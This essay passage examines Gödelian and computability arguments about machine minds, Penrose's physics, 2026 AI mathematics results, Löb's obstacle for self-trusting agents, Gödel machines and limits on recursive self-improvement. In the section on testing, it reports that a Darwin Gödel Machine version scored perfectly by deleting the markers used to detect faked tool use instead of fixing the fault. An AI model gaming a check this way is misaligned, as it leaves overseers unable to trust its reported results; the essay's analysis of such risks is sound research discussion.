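Anyone who accepted both Peano arithmetic and every sentence that Writer produces would contradict herself, because Peano arithmetic can disprove the Gödel sentence of the second system. To avoid this, she would have to pick out the consistent systems first, which no program can do in every case. *On the Anti-Mechanist Arguments* (2020) gives a general theorem that Lucas's way of beating every machine leads to inconsistency. Replying that people pick out the consistent systems by some means that no program can copy would again assume what Lucas's argument was supposed to prove.

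The 2025 version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on Gödel's theorems reports a wide consensus that these arguments against mechanism fail. Its author, Panu Raatikainen, is one of the critics, and in another paper he lists others who have found such arguments flawed, beginning with Gödel and Turing. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel’s Theorem* describes several kinds of objection, some to the claim that human minds are consistent and others to the argument's idealisations. Penrose continued to defend his second argument, including in a 2006 lecture in Vienna and in a version published in 2011.

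The consensus is about Penrose's argument and leaves open whether mechanism is true. Feferman rejected mechanism for other reasons. The mathematics that AI systems produced in 2026 doesn't settle the question either, because Penrose's claim is about everything people could prove in principle, and a program could prove many famous theorems without being able to prove all of that.

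## What non-computable thought would mean for machines

If the critics are wrong and no program can reproduce human mathematical insight, then something in the brain would have to follow a physical law that no program can simulate. Otherwise, a program could simulate everything that happens in a mathematician's brain and so produce every proof she writes down.

### The physics Penrose needs

Present-day quantum mechanics doesn't contain such a law. A quantum computer stores information in qubits, each of which can be in a combination of 0 and 1. An ordinary program can describe n qubits with 2ⁿ numbers and recalculate them after each step. At 16 bytes per number, 30 qubits take about 17 gigabytes of memory and 50 take about 18 petabytes. The simulation soon becomes impractical, but a problem still counts as computable if solving it takes an enormous, finite amount of time and memory. A quantum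 computer could factor large numbers far faster than any known method on an ordinary computer, but it can't compute anything that an ordinary program can't.

Penrose looks for the missing law in a part of quantum mechanics that physicists still argue about. A particle can be in a superposition, which is a combination of two positions, but anyone who measures it finds it in only one of them. The usual theory gives the probability of each result and treats the outcome as random. Penrose proposes that gravity makes a superposition collapse into one position even if nobody measures it, after roughly this time:

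> τ ≈ ħ/E

Here ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π, about 1.05 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds. E is the energy it would take to pull two copies of the object apart against their mutual gravity. Heavier objects have a larger E, so their superpositions collapse sooner.

The anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff suggested that this happens in microtubules, the hollow protein tubes that help cells keep their shape. *Quantum Models of Consciousness from a Quantum Information Science Perspective* (2025) reviews the theory he and Penrose developed, in which the proteins enter a shared superposition, carry out a quantum computation, and produce a moment of conscious experience when the superposition collapses. Penrose and Hameroff estimated that a collapse after 25 milliseconds would involve about 20 billion proteins.

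Contact with surrounding molecules destroys superpositions. In 2000 the physicist Max Tegmark estimated that a superposition in a microtubule would last about 10⁻¹³ seconds, 250 billion times too short. Scott Hagan, Hameroff and Jack Tuszynski replied in 2002 that he had analysed the wrong model. He had assumed that electric charges were in two places tens of nanometres apart, but their theory requires a separation only about as wide as an atomic nucleus. With this and other corrections, they calculated 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ seconds, still at least 250 times too short. They argued that ordered water and gel around the microtubules might make the superposition last another thousand times longer.

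Experiments so far have tested the Penrose–Hameroff theory only indirectly. In 2024 researchers gave rats epothilone B, a drug that stabilises microtubules, and found that the rats took about 69 seconds longer to lose consciousness under an anaesthetic gas. Microtubules may therefore have a role in anaesthesia, but the experiment doesn't show that quantum effects are involved. An underground experiment in Italy, published in 2021, looked for faint radiation predicted by Lajos Diósi's related theory of collapse and found none. That ruled out the simplest version of Diósi's theory, but Penrose's version doesn't predict the radiation. No experiment of 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested the theory directly. *Integrated Information in Relational Quantum Dynamics (RQD)* (2025) notes that critics still doubt both that superpositions can last in a warm, wet brain and that Penrose's kind of collapse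 happens.

Besides a long-lasting superposition, Penrose needs the outcome of each collapse to follow a non-computable rule instead of being random, and he needs the brain to use that rule to recognise mathematical truths. Nobody has proposed a specific rule of this kind. The formula for τ doesn't qualify because it is computable.

*Quantum information theoretic approach to the hard problem of consciousness* (2025) objects instead that in this theory consciousness is a product of the collapses and doesn't cause anything. The collapses themselves could still affect what a mathematician writes, but the objection weakens Penrose's idea that mathematicians find proofs *because* they consciously understand them.

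### Chaos and analogue brains

Other critics of digital minds appeal to chaos. Highfield (2026), in *Digital machines can't even simulate simple chaos faithfully*, describes work by Peter Coveney and colleagues on a simple chaotic process. In one version, you start with a number between 0 and 1, double it, drop any whole part and repeat. Starting from 0.8125, this gives 0.625, 0.25, 0.5, 0, and then 0 forever. A computer normally stores a number with finitely many binary digits, and each doubling removes one, so every run ends at 0. For almost all real starting numbers, the true sequence never settles into a repeating pattern. Highfield points out that storing more digits doesn't fix the problem, and he suggests that a digital computer may be equally unable to reproduce an analogue brain.

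For the doubling process, though, a program can simply add a random binary digit to the end of the number at each step. It then follows a true sequence from a random starting point, to within the last digit stored. A brain is full of random molecular motion, so it doesn't preserve unlimited digits either. Also, Highfield's argument is about consciousness and includes no example of a task that a digital machine would fail.

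Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith argue that human intelligence can't be computation, because people cope with some complex systems that no computer can adequately model. Simon (2024), in *Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?*, replies that the argument depends on what "cope" means. People don't cope if that means doing as well as someone with accurate models would, and if it means something less demanding, a computer may be able to cope too.

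Landgrebe and Smith also argue that the brain is too complex to emulate. Simon answers that an emulation could work as a brain does without reproducing exactly what one particular brain would do.

### Building a device that uses the same physics

If brains use a non-computable process, engineers could in principle build a device that uses it too. Penrose accepts this in *Shadows of the Mind*, where he writes that his arguments don't rule out a genuinely intelligent device, as long as a computation doesn't control it and it uses the physical action that produces human awareness. He thought it was too early to say whether or when anyone could build one, because nobody had a theory of that action.

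Penrose's argument would therefore limit digital computers, not artificial minds in general. A superintelligence could be a digital computer with one non-digital component. Until that component was built, the computer could consult human mathematicians when it needed their insight.

Campero, Shiller and colleagues (2025), in *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?*, separate objections about what a system can do from objections about its algorithms or its material. Penrose's objection is of the first kind, because he argues that computers lack an ability. If the objection were instead that consciousness requires living cells, an unconscious machine might still do everything a person can.

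Hypercomputation is the study of machines that could compute more than a Turing machine. Ord's *Hypercomputation* surveys ten designs. One, the accelerated Turing machine, does each step in half the time of the step before. If the first step takes half a second, the machine completes infinitely many steps in one second. To find out whether a program halts, the machine runs it and writes a 1 in a reserved square if the program stops. After one second, the square contains a 1 if the program halts and is blank if it doesn't.

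A machine that takes half a second for its first step and half as long for each later step is mathematically consistent, but known physics rules out building it. By the Margolus–Levitin theorem, its 200th step would need about 2.7 × 10²⁶ joules, roughly what the Sun gives off in 0.7 seconds, and each later step would need twice as much as the last. Other hypercomputer designs need infinite memory or a source of information that no program could generate. The mathematics of hypercomputation doesn't imply that any such machine can exist, whereas Penrose claims that human brains already do something no Turing machine can.

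Ord concludes that the negative results of Gödel and Turing depend on the nature of physics. If Penrose were right about the brain, machines that used the same process might escape some of the limits that apply to programs, but they would face new ones. A machine that solved the halting problem for all ordinary programs couldn't solve it for all machines of its own kind, because Turing's argument would apply again. Even so, non-computable physics wouldn't help show that artificial intelligence must stop near the human level.

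### Mathematics without the insight

A digital computer without the supposed insight might still surpass people at every task that matters. Penrose's conclusion is about an infinite set of statements, but people will only ever ask finitely many yes-or-no questions. For any finite list of questions, some program gives all the right answers, even if only by storing them. Nobody knows how to write a program that answers everything people will ever ask, and it might be impractically long, but non-computability doesn't rule it out. Experiments are needed to find out how well a program of practical size can do.

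In 2026 AI systems solved three of the most famous open problems in mathematics. The first was about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reports that in September 10,000 AI agents, directed by mathematicians at OpenAI, showed that solutions in three dimensions can "blow up". Williams's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) reports that the mathematicians Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster announced a stronger result in November.

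On the same day, Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis implies that the number of primes up to n stays close to a simple estimate, which treats each whole number x as having a 1 in ln x chance of being prime. Up to a million, the estimate is about 78,627 and the true number is 78,498. The proof is 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The maintainers of Lean's main mathematics library certified the statement and the proof as correct the day after its release (Lean and Mathlib communities, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). Alpöge wrote that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in McBurnett, *After the heroes*, 2026).

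The third result, in December, settled the invariant subspace problem. When a ball spins, its axis stays in place. Mathematicians had asked whether every bounded linear operator on an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space similarly maps some closed subspace, other than the zero subspace and the whole space, into itself. A Claude model constructed an operator with no such subspace. *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) found that the formal proof passed three independent proof checkers.

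These results do not affect Penrose's formal argument, because that argument concerns everything people could prove in principle. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) also reports that the Riemann proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms. The proof therefore lies within a single formal system, which has a Gödel sentence if it is consistent.

Nor do the results show that the machines understood what they proved.

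The results do rule out inferring a limit on machine mathematics from his argument. Penrose thinks mathematicians rely on non-computable understanding throughout their work, not only when thinking about Gödel sentences. If solving hard problems required that understanding, digital computers should have got stuck well before the Riemann hypothesis. So either the problems they have solved didn't require it, or it is computable.

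Aaronson (2026), in *LLMs and self-referentiality*, reached a similar view on 1 September, a week before the Navier–Stokes announcement. He compares Penrose, who thought self-reference revealed something that no program could capture, with Douglas Hofstadter, whose book *Gödel, Escher, Bach* treated it as the secret of intelligence. Aaronson argues that both were wrong about AI, because developers built systems that outperform most people at most well-defined intellectual tasks without designing any self-reference into them. The systems can talk about themselves, but they learned to do so the same way they learned to talk about everything else. He leaves open whether Penrose is right that consciousness depends on exotic physics.

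Aaronson's point is stronger against Hofstadter than against Penrose. Penrose used self-reference to construct a question that a given program can't answer. He never claimed that programs needed more self-reference. He could in principle construct such a question for today's systems, and Aaronson's evidence shows only that being unable to answer it didn't stop them from becoming very capable.

### Whether a proof needs a human reader

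The best current case against counting these results as mathematical success is about understanding and doesn't use Penrose's argument. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue that mathematicians value proofs partly because they can grasp the ideas, share them and check them without taking anyone's word. The Riemann proof doesn't yet offer this. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, puts its length at about 60,000 pages as a paper. McBurnett quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". Rubinstein's draft guide is 265 pages long and still depends on thirteen unproved hypotheses.

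De Toffoli and Duede have identified a real loss, but it may be temporary. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, Aaronson (2026) expects mathematicians to reconstruct the ideas for themselves, though he thinks this will probably take years. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that mathematicians have already done so for a weaker result that AI proved earlier in the autumn. If people never understand some machine proofs, they will gain less from them, but a machine could still establish the same truths and use them in its next proof.

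A more serious worry is that understanding might be needed to choose which questions to ask. People posed all three problems that AI solved, and the Riemann hypothesis dates from 1859. A machine that could solve any problem it was given but never thought of a good one would fall well short of the best mathematicians. The 2026 results don't show whether AI systems have this weakness. If AI systems do have it, Penrose's argument doesn't explain it, because a question can be worth asking whether or not any program can answer it.

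## Self-improvement without proof of one's own soundness

Penrose used Gödel's theorem to compare machines with people, but the most direct argument from Gödel to a limit on self-improvement compares a machine with the successor it is about to build. If a system changes itself only when it can prove that the change is good, it will eventually have to prove something about a successor that also relies on proof. A theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 makes this difficult.

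### Löb's theorem

Löb showed that any formal system S with enough arithmetic can prove "if A is provable in S, then A is true" only if S also proves A. This holds for every sentence A, even though the quoted statement expresses only confidence in S's own proofs.

The argument uses Gödel's second theorem, that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency. Suppose S proves "if A is provable in S, then A is true". Adding the axiom "A is false" to S gives a new system, which can prove that A isn't provable in S. But any contradiction in the new system would give a proof by contradiction of A in S. The new system can therefore prove its own consistency, so by the second theorem it must be inconsistent, which means S proves A.

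Now let A be "0 = 1". If S could prove "if 0 = 1 is provable in S, then 0 = 1", it would also prove 0 = 1. So if S is consistent, it can't prove this case of "whatever S proves is true", and therefore can't prove every case.

Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, applies this to a machine that may take a certain action only after proving a certain sentence. The machine builds an assistant that uses the same formal system, and the assistant reports that it has found a proof. The machine can then conclude that the sentence is provable, but not that it is true. It has to fetch the proof and check every line, even though it has already concluded that the check will succeed. The machine has the same difficulty with its own work, where a short argument might show that a proof exists even though the proof itself would be too long to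 write down.

One repair is to let the machine act on a sentence if it proves either the sentence itself or that the sentence is provable. Weaver shows that this isn't enough. S can prove that, for every number n, it can prove "n does not code a proof of 0 = 1". Either n doesn't code such a proof, and a calculation confirms this, or it does, and S is inconsistent and proves everything. But S can't prove "no number codes a proof of 0 = 1", because that would be a proof of its own consistency. So a machine might be able to prove that it can verify every case of a general claim and still not be allowed to act on the claim.

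### The Gödel machine

The best-known design for a self-improver that works by proof is the Gödel machine. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, describes a program that can rewrite any part of its own code, as follows:

1. The initial code has two parts. One is an ordinary problem-solving program, which may be quite poor, and the other is a proof searcher.
2. The searcher starts from axioms that describe the hardware, the initial code, whatever the designers know about the environment, and a utility function. Utility is typically the total reward the machine can expect over the rest of its life. An axiom might state, for example, that the total goes up by 3 whenever two particular input bits are both 1.
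3. The searcher tries out programs that write proofs. They can extend a proof only by adding an axiom or applying a valid rule, so no false step can get in. Alongside each proof they write a candidate rewrite, called switchprog.
4. The search continues until it produces a proof that running switchprog now would give higher utility than leaving the code as it is.
5. The machine then runs switchprog, which may replace everything, including the proof searcher.

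In step 4, leaving the code as it is includes continuing to search, which may lead to a better rewrite later. The machine therefore switches only if it can prove that switching now is better than waiting. Schmidhuber concludes that each rewrite is globally optimal, given the axioms and the machine's resources.

He also acknowledges a limit that follows directly from Gödel. Even with unlimited computing power, the machine "must ignore those self-improvements whose effectiveness it cannot prove". In some contrived environments it could never prove that any rewrite was useful, so it would run its original code forever. A machine with limited time and memory also misses improvements whose proofs are too long to find.

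A Gödel machine can't get around this limit by adopting stronger axioms either. *Co-Recursive Semantic Self-Extension* quotes Schmidhuber's condition that the machine may replace its axioms only with theorems that follow from the original ones. The machine can become much faster at finding proofs, but what is provable from its axioms stays the same.

Löb's theorem adds a difficulty when the new code will also rewrite itself. To show that switching is worthwhile, the machine has to reason about those later rewrites. The natural argument is that they will be good because the new code will first prove that each one is. But if the new code uses the same axioms, this argument depends on whatever those axioms prove being true, which the machine can't establish. It can still approve a change whose benefit doesn't depend on later proofs, such as a faster way of doing multiplication.

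### Trust that runs down

In 2013 Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and Marcello Herreshoff called this problem the Löbian obstacle. They were looking for agents that "tile", meaning each can approve a successor built on the same principles.

A chain of agents shows the difficulty. U₀ is Peano arithmetic, U₁ is U₀ plus the assumption that whatever U₀ proves is true, U₂ adds the same assumption about U₁, and so on. Each agent may act only if it can prove that the action is safe, and building a successor counts as an action.

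Suppose the first agent uses U₃ and wants to build a child that uses U₂. It can argue that the child will act only when U₂ proves the action safe, and that whatever U₂ proves is true, so the child's actions will be safe. The child can approve a grandchild that uses U₁, and the grandchild can approve an agent that uses U₀. That last agent can approve only successors that use fragments of Peano arithmetic, and a descending sequence of these also ends. No agent in this chain can approve a child that uses its own system or a stronger one.

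The number of generations here is always finite, though starting with a stronger system allows more of them. An agent at stage ω, whose system combines all the finite stages, could give its child U₁₀₀₀ or U₁₀₀₀₀₀₀, but whichever it picks, only finitely many generations can follow. Each generation may be faster than the one before, but it can prove less. The sequences that Turing and Feferman studied get stronger instead of weaker because someone adds a new axiom at each stage without proving it from the old ones.

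A parent can still prove particular facts about its child, for instance that the child sorts lists correctly or never deletes a certain file. The obstacle arises only when the parent can't predict what the child will do and has to rely on the child's proofs in general. That is the normal case for self-improvement, because a parent that could predict every decision of a cleverer child would have little reason to build it.

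### Ways round the obstacle

The simplest solution is to let the successor think but not act. Weaver suggests treating it as an assistant that only proves theorems, or forbidding a self-modifying machine from rewriting certain parts of its code, though those parts would then never improve.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found two ways to construct an infinite sequence of agents in which each agent can justify activating the next and none falls below a chosen level of mathematical strength. Weaver calls the constructions clever but says they have a "nonstandard flavor", which his own version also illustrates and which he thinks is probably unavoidable.

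In Weaver's version, a sentence is "assertible" if it has some kind of perfect rational justification, whether or not a particular formal system proves it. His system can prove that all its own theorems are assertible. This form of self-trust doesn't conflict with Löb's theorem because the system can't in general infer A from "A is assertible". The first agent may take an action if it can prove that the action would make a certain statement true. The statement is "the goal is achieved" with "it is assertible that" written in front of it κ₁ times. Relying on the next agent adds one more "it is assertible that", so the next agent's number, κ₂, must be κ₁ − 1.

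A sequence of whole numbers can't go down by one forever, but any finite part of this sequence is possible, since κ₁ could be 1,000 for a chain of 1,000 agents. Deriving a contradiction would use only finitely many of the axioms, so the whole infinite list is consistent. One drawback is that κ₁ isn't any actual number, although Weaver suggests thinking of it as unspecified and very large. Another is that the agents never prove outright that they will achieve the goal, only that this is assertible many times over.

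A different approach replaces proof with probability. No language of this kind can define truth for its own sentences, but MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) announced a result by Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász showing that a language can describe its own probabilities. If the system gives a sentence φ a probability between a and b, it can be certain that it does:

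> if a < P(φ) < b, then P(a < P(φ) < b) = 1

In *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, Yudkowsky illustrates this with the sentence "You assign this statement a probability less than 30%." The sentence is true if you assign it 29 per cent and false if you assign it 30 per cent. The system assigns it almost exactly 30 per cent, but remains slightly unsure whether its own probability is above or below 30 per cent. It can be certain that the probability is between 29.99 and 30.001 per cent, but not of the exact value.

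The proof shows that suitable probabilities exist but gives no way to compute them. Yudkowsky wrote that it didn't yet resolve the obstacle, because nobody had shown how a self-modifying agent would use it. *Reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence* presents a later impossibility result. The system can obey the rule above, but it can't assign positive probability to the statement that it is coherent and obeys a version of that rule stated in its own language.

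*Logical Induction* (2016), by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues, describes a method that a computer could run for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements and continually revising them. The program sets the probabilities like prices in a betting market, so that no efficient betting strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. In the long run, it treats its own future probabilities as reliable. On the assumption that it will later give a statement more than 90 per cent, it already gives that statement about 90 per cent or more. But the guarantees hold only in the limit, and the program is far too slow for practical use.

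Limiting the length of proofs helps less than one might hope. For any fixed limit, such as a million symbols, S can prove "if A has a proof of at most a million symbols, then A is true" by checking every text up to that length. If one of them is a proof of A, then S proves A, and if none is, S proves that no such proof exists. Either result establishes the conditional. Nobody could carry out such a search, so a practical system would want one short argument that covers all large limits. In 2016 Andrew Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length, which shows that such an argument is again available only for statements the system can prove anyway.

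Another option is to change the logic. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) points out that the obstacle also affects the standard logics of knowledge and belief, which underlie most models of rational agents, and proposes two logics that avoid it.

*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) drops the requirement of proof and studies agents that maximise expected utility. In its simplest model, an agent chooses its entire policy at once, meaning what it would do in every possible situation. The agent's success depends only on its behaviour, not on what produced that behaviour. For any policy that includes self-modification, another produces the same behaviour without it. The two are equally good, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself.

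As Demski and colleagues acknowledge, this avoids the real problem, because a powerful agent can't work out its whole policy in advance. Their next theorem lets the agent make one decision at a time, but requires assuming that if a policy is at least as good overall as the agent's own, each of that policy's actions also looks at least as good as the agent's. They call this a "bold and unjustifiable assumption" that the agent's own decisions are good. Both theorems give conditions for stability, under which an agent wouldn't want to change, but don't show that it could build something more capable.

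Too much trust in successors also causes a problem, known as the procrastination paradox. It arises in an endless line of agents, each of which succeeds if it or any later agent presses a button. Each agent reasons that a later one will press the button and so doesn't press it, and nobody ever does. According to *Reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox*, Christiano's probabilistic logic allows this outcome, and so does a related method that uses "reflective oracles".

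The paradox needs an infinite line of agents, because a last agent would have nobody to rely on and would press the button. Making late success worth less might also help. The fault is still believable, since a system that always built a better successor before starting its real work would never do that work unless it had a deadline.

### Measuring instead of proving

All these difficulties arise from requiring an agent to justify trust in a successor in advance. The sequence of weaker and weaker systems arises only if that justification has to be a proof, and people don't normally require one. Engineers test a new version against the old one, and mathematicians have made progress for more than two thousand years without proving their own soundness.

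Schmidhuber wrote that Gödel's restrictions shouldn't worry us, because when no proof exists that a rewrite is useful, "humans cannot do much either". This is his weakest argument, because people can try the rewrite without a proof and see what happens.

Tests can mislead, but proofs about the world are not certain either. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out that an agent that reasons by proof has to start from assumed probabilities for what it will observe and how reliable its memory is. Its proofs about the environment are therefore no more reliable than statistical calculations. The Gödel machine has the same weakness, since its proof that a rewrite raises expected reward is only as good as its axioms about the environment.

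The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang, Jeff Clune and others introduced in 2025, keeps Schmidhuber's idea of a program that rewrites its own code but replaces the proof with a benchmark. It starts with a coding agent, a language model with a program that lets it read files, edit code and run commands. In each round, the system picks an agent from an archive. That agent looks at problems it failed to solve and proposes a change to its own code. The system then tests the new version on programming tasks and adds it to the archive if it can still edit code.

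After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50 per cent of the tasks from SWE-bench, a set of real problems from open-source software, compared with 20 per cent for the first agent. On Polyglot, which tests programming in several languages, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. The archive keeps versions that score worse than their parents, because a change that lowers the score at first can lead to a better agent later.

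These figures show that a program can make useful changes to its own code without proving anything about them. They show less about how far the process could go, because the language model stayed the same and the system improved only the program around it. Jiang Zhang and colleagues classify almost all present systems as weak self-improvers, which get better at tasks within a fixed framework without clearly getting better at improving themselves. They add that language models that revise their reasoning without an external check often fail to correct their mistakes and sometimes do worse.

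Later systems measure agents differently. The Huxley Gödel Machine evaluates an agent partly by how well its descendants are likely to do, which comes closer to measuring the ability to improve. In the Red Queen Gödel Machine of 2026, the evaluators evolve along with the agents, but within set periods so that the standard doesn't shift constantly. Neither system needs an agent to prove that its own reasoning is sound, so Löb's theorem doesn't limit how many generations they can run.

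### What testing gives up

A new version that passes a test may still be wrong elsewhere, or pursue different goals from the old one. In one experiment, the developers of the Darwin Gödel Machine asked it to stop its agents from pretending to have used tools. One version got a perfect score by removing the markers used to detect this, without fixing the problem.

Passing random tests can make a fault unlikely but can't rule it out. A program that fails in one case in 1,000 would still pass 3,000 random tests about 5 per cent of the time. Small risks also add up over many rounds of self-improvement. If each round had a 1 in 1,000 chance of corrupting the system's goals, and nobody repaired the damage, the goals would survive 100 rounds about 90 per cent of the time but 1,000 rounds only about 37 per cent of the time. A valid proof that every round preserves the goals would remove this risk,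 provided its axioms were true and the formal goal matched what people wanted.

Developers can combine proof and testing. In *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, Amin proposes that a program's modifications to itself should carry proofs, and she thinks advances in verification and language models have made this more realistic. Developers could require a system to prove that each new version keeps a few essential properties, such as leaving the off switch alone, and use tests to find out whether it is more capable. Löb's theorem doesn't rule this out, because a proof about the off switch doesn't require the system to prove that all its reasoning is sound.

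## How many rounds of self-improvement the limits allow

Löb's theorem restricts a system that must prove its successors trustworthy, but a system that relies on tests can continue to improve itself. Some people argue that no program can write a better program than itself, which would prevent even a system that relies on tests from completing one round of self-improvement.

### Whether a program can write a better one

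Mahoney (2008), in *Is there a model for RSI?*, a message to a mailing list, collected arguments for and against recursive self-improvement. One of those against was that an agent able to produce a more intelligent agent "would already be that smart". Yampolskiy, in *On the Limits of Recursively Self-Improving AGI*, turns this idea into a proof by contradiction:

1. Suppose that a program, R1, can't solve a certain problem.
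2. Suppose that R1 rewrites itself as R2, which can solve it.
3. Writing R2 could count as part of R1's own way of solving the problem.
4. R1 could therefore solve the problem after all, which contradicts the starting assumption.
5. So R1 can't turn itself into a program that solves anything R1 couldn't.

The proof works if "solve" means solve eventually, with unlimited time and memory. R1 can write R2, run it and output its answer, so a program that rewrites itself without outside help never makes a non-computable problem computable. People who expect superintelligence predict a gain in speed instead, with later systems solving in days problems that earlier ones couldn't have solved in centuries.

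Suppose a program, R1, looks up names in an unsorted list of a billion by reading from the top at a billion comparisons a second. It takes half a second on average to find a name. R1 then spends about 30 seconds sorting the list and writes R2, which finds any name by repeatedly halving the sorted list. R2 needs about 30 comparisons per name, which take about 30 billionths of a second. R2 can therefore meet a demand for 1,000 names a second that R1 can't, even though R1 wrote R2 and both programs would eventually find every name.

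In his third step, Yampolskiy counts the 30 seconds of sorting as part of answering each question, but R1 only has to sort the list once. He also doesn't account for the possibility that R1 could write R2 for a computer with more memory than its own.

The essay *Complexity and Intelligence* compares this reasoning to the claim that "Einstein's mother must have been one heck of a physicist". In *contra anton on kolmogorov complexity and recursive self*, a forum discussion of a similar argument, a commenter adds that any such argument must avoid also proving evolution impossible.

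### Short descriptions of capable programs

Mahoney's other argument uses Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that outputs a given text. A million zeros have low complexity because a very short program can print them. A million random coin tosses almost certainly have a complexity of about a million bits, because they have no pattern that a shorter program could use.

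Mahoney's 2008 list included the claim that no program can output a program more complex than itself. Peter de Blanc replied with a counterexample, a machine that prints a copy of itself with the model number increased by one. This produces an endless series of different machines. Only finitely many machines are no more complex than the original, so some machine in the series must print one more complex than itself. McCabe (2008), in a reply to *Is there a model for RSI?*, gives the correct rule, which is that the complexity of a program's output can exceed the sum of the complexities of the program and its input by at most a small constant.

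Mahoney later worked out how far a self-improving program could go under this rule. According to Yampolskiy, he proved that the complexity of the nth program in the sequence is at most of the order of log n. The reason is that a short recipe produces the nth program:

1. Start with the original program, P₁.
2. Run the current program to get its successor, and repeat until you reach program number n.

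The recipe consists of P₁, the instruction to repeat, and the number n. Only n gets longer as the rounds go on. Legg, in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, gives a way of coding n that takes at most log₂ n + 2 log₂ log₂ n + 1 bits. If K stands for complexity, then

> K(Pₙ) ≤ c + log₂ n + 2 log₂ log₂ n

where c is a constant that includes the length of P₁. For the millionth program, the code for n takes at most 30 bits, which is less than four characters of ordinary text. Yampolskiy infers that a self-improving program could gain very little knowledge in practice.

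The bound is correct, but it doesn't limit what the millionth program can do. Getting that program from the recipe requires all the work of the first million rounds, which Kolmogorov complexity doesn't measure. A commenter in *contra anton* gives the example of AlphaZero after one game against itself and after 10²⁰ games. The two versions have almost the same complexity, because their code differs only in the number of games to play, but only the second is a strong opponent without further training.

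Higher complexity isn't a sign of greater ability. Adding random bits to a program raises its complexity but does nothing useful. Another commenter compares two programs that predict the path of a ball thrown on the Moon. One stores a hundred measured positions and draws straight lines between them. The other calculates a parabola from the ball's starting position and velocity and the Moon's gravity, so it is simpler and more accurate. McCabe similarly argues that a billion computers may be hardly more complex than one but can do far more.

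Outside data removes the bound, because the complexity of any data a system takes in as it improves is added to the right-hand side of the formula. A terabyte of measurements could add 8 × 10¹² bits, compared with the 30 bits that come from counting a million rounds. Mahoney intended his definition to exclude such data. Denis (2008), in a reply to *A model of RSI*, quotes him as ruling out any "external information not available at the start", which also excludes human education and evolution. Mahoney's arguments in favour of self-improvement nevertheless include a natural example of a system that gains information from outside. By his figures, human genes contain about 10⁷ bits of information, and the brains they produce can learn about 10⁹ bits.

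A theorem of Legg's gives Mahoney's argument some support. For any program that predicts the next bit of a sequence, a programmer can write a slightly longer program that runs the predictor at each step and outputs the opposite bit, so the predictor is wrong every time. A predictor that can learn every sequence with a generating program of up to n bits must therefore have a complexity of roughly n bits or more. Without outside data, a self-improving program's complexity can exceed its starting length by only the few bits needed to specify the number of rounds, so it can't become such a predictor for any n far above that length.

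This is a real limit on closed systems, but it means only that the predictor must fail on some sequence, such as one designed to contradict it. Legg also shows that a simple predictor can learn sequences of any complexity. For example, a program that always predicts 0 will eventually be right about any sequence that becomes all zeros, however complicated its beginning.

### The fastest possible program

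Self-improvement would also stop if a system reached the best possible program. Levin has already discovered a program that is the best possible, up to a constant factor, for a large class of problems, which would seem to leave little to improve. He says it applies to any search problem, meaning one whose solutions are easy to check.

Computational Complexity's *Universal Search* (2003) explains how the method factors a number. The search lists all possible programs and spends half its time running the first, a quarter running the second, an eighth running the third, and so on, until one of them outputs a factor. If the fastest factoring program is ith on the list, the search takes at most about 2ⁱ times as long as that program. This multiplier stays the same however large the number is.

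That factor can be very large. *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* (Hutter, 2002) describes a version that gives each program a share of the time according to its length, which makes the factor 2ˡ for a program of l bits. If the best program has 1,000 bits, the length of 125 characters of text, the search could take about 10³⁰¹ times as long as running that program alone.

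Hutter found a method that reduces the factor to 5. It starts with any correct program for the problem, however slow, and divides its time between three jobs:

- It spends 10 per cent searching for proofs that some other program gives the same outputs within a stated time limit.
- It spends 10 per cent calculating those time limits for the input at hand.
- It spends 80 per cent running the program with the lowest limit so far.

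For example, when Hutter wrote, nobody knew whether two n-by-n grids of numbers could be multiplied in about n² log n steps. If there is a method that provably does so, Hutter's program takes at most about five times as long on large enough grids, even if nobody ever discovers the method. But the program must first find the proof by working through all shorter ones. For a proof of 10,000 bits, Hutter's estimate of the delay comes to more than 10³⁰⁰⁰ steps.

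These programs are nearly unbeatable by a standard that ignores constant overhead, but nobody could use them for anything substantial. A self-improving system that began with Levin's search could become 10³⁰⁰ times faster, and complexity theorists would still put the first and last versions in the same class. So the existence of a nearly optimal program doesn't mean that little practical improvement remains.

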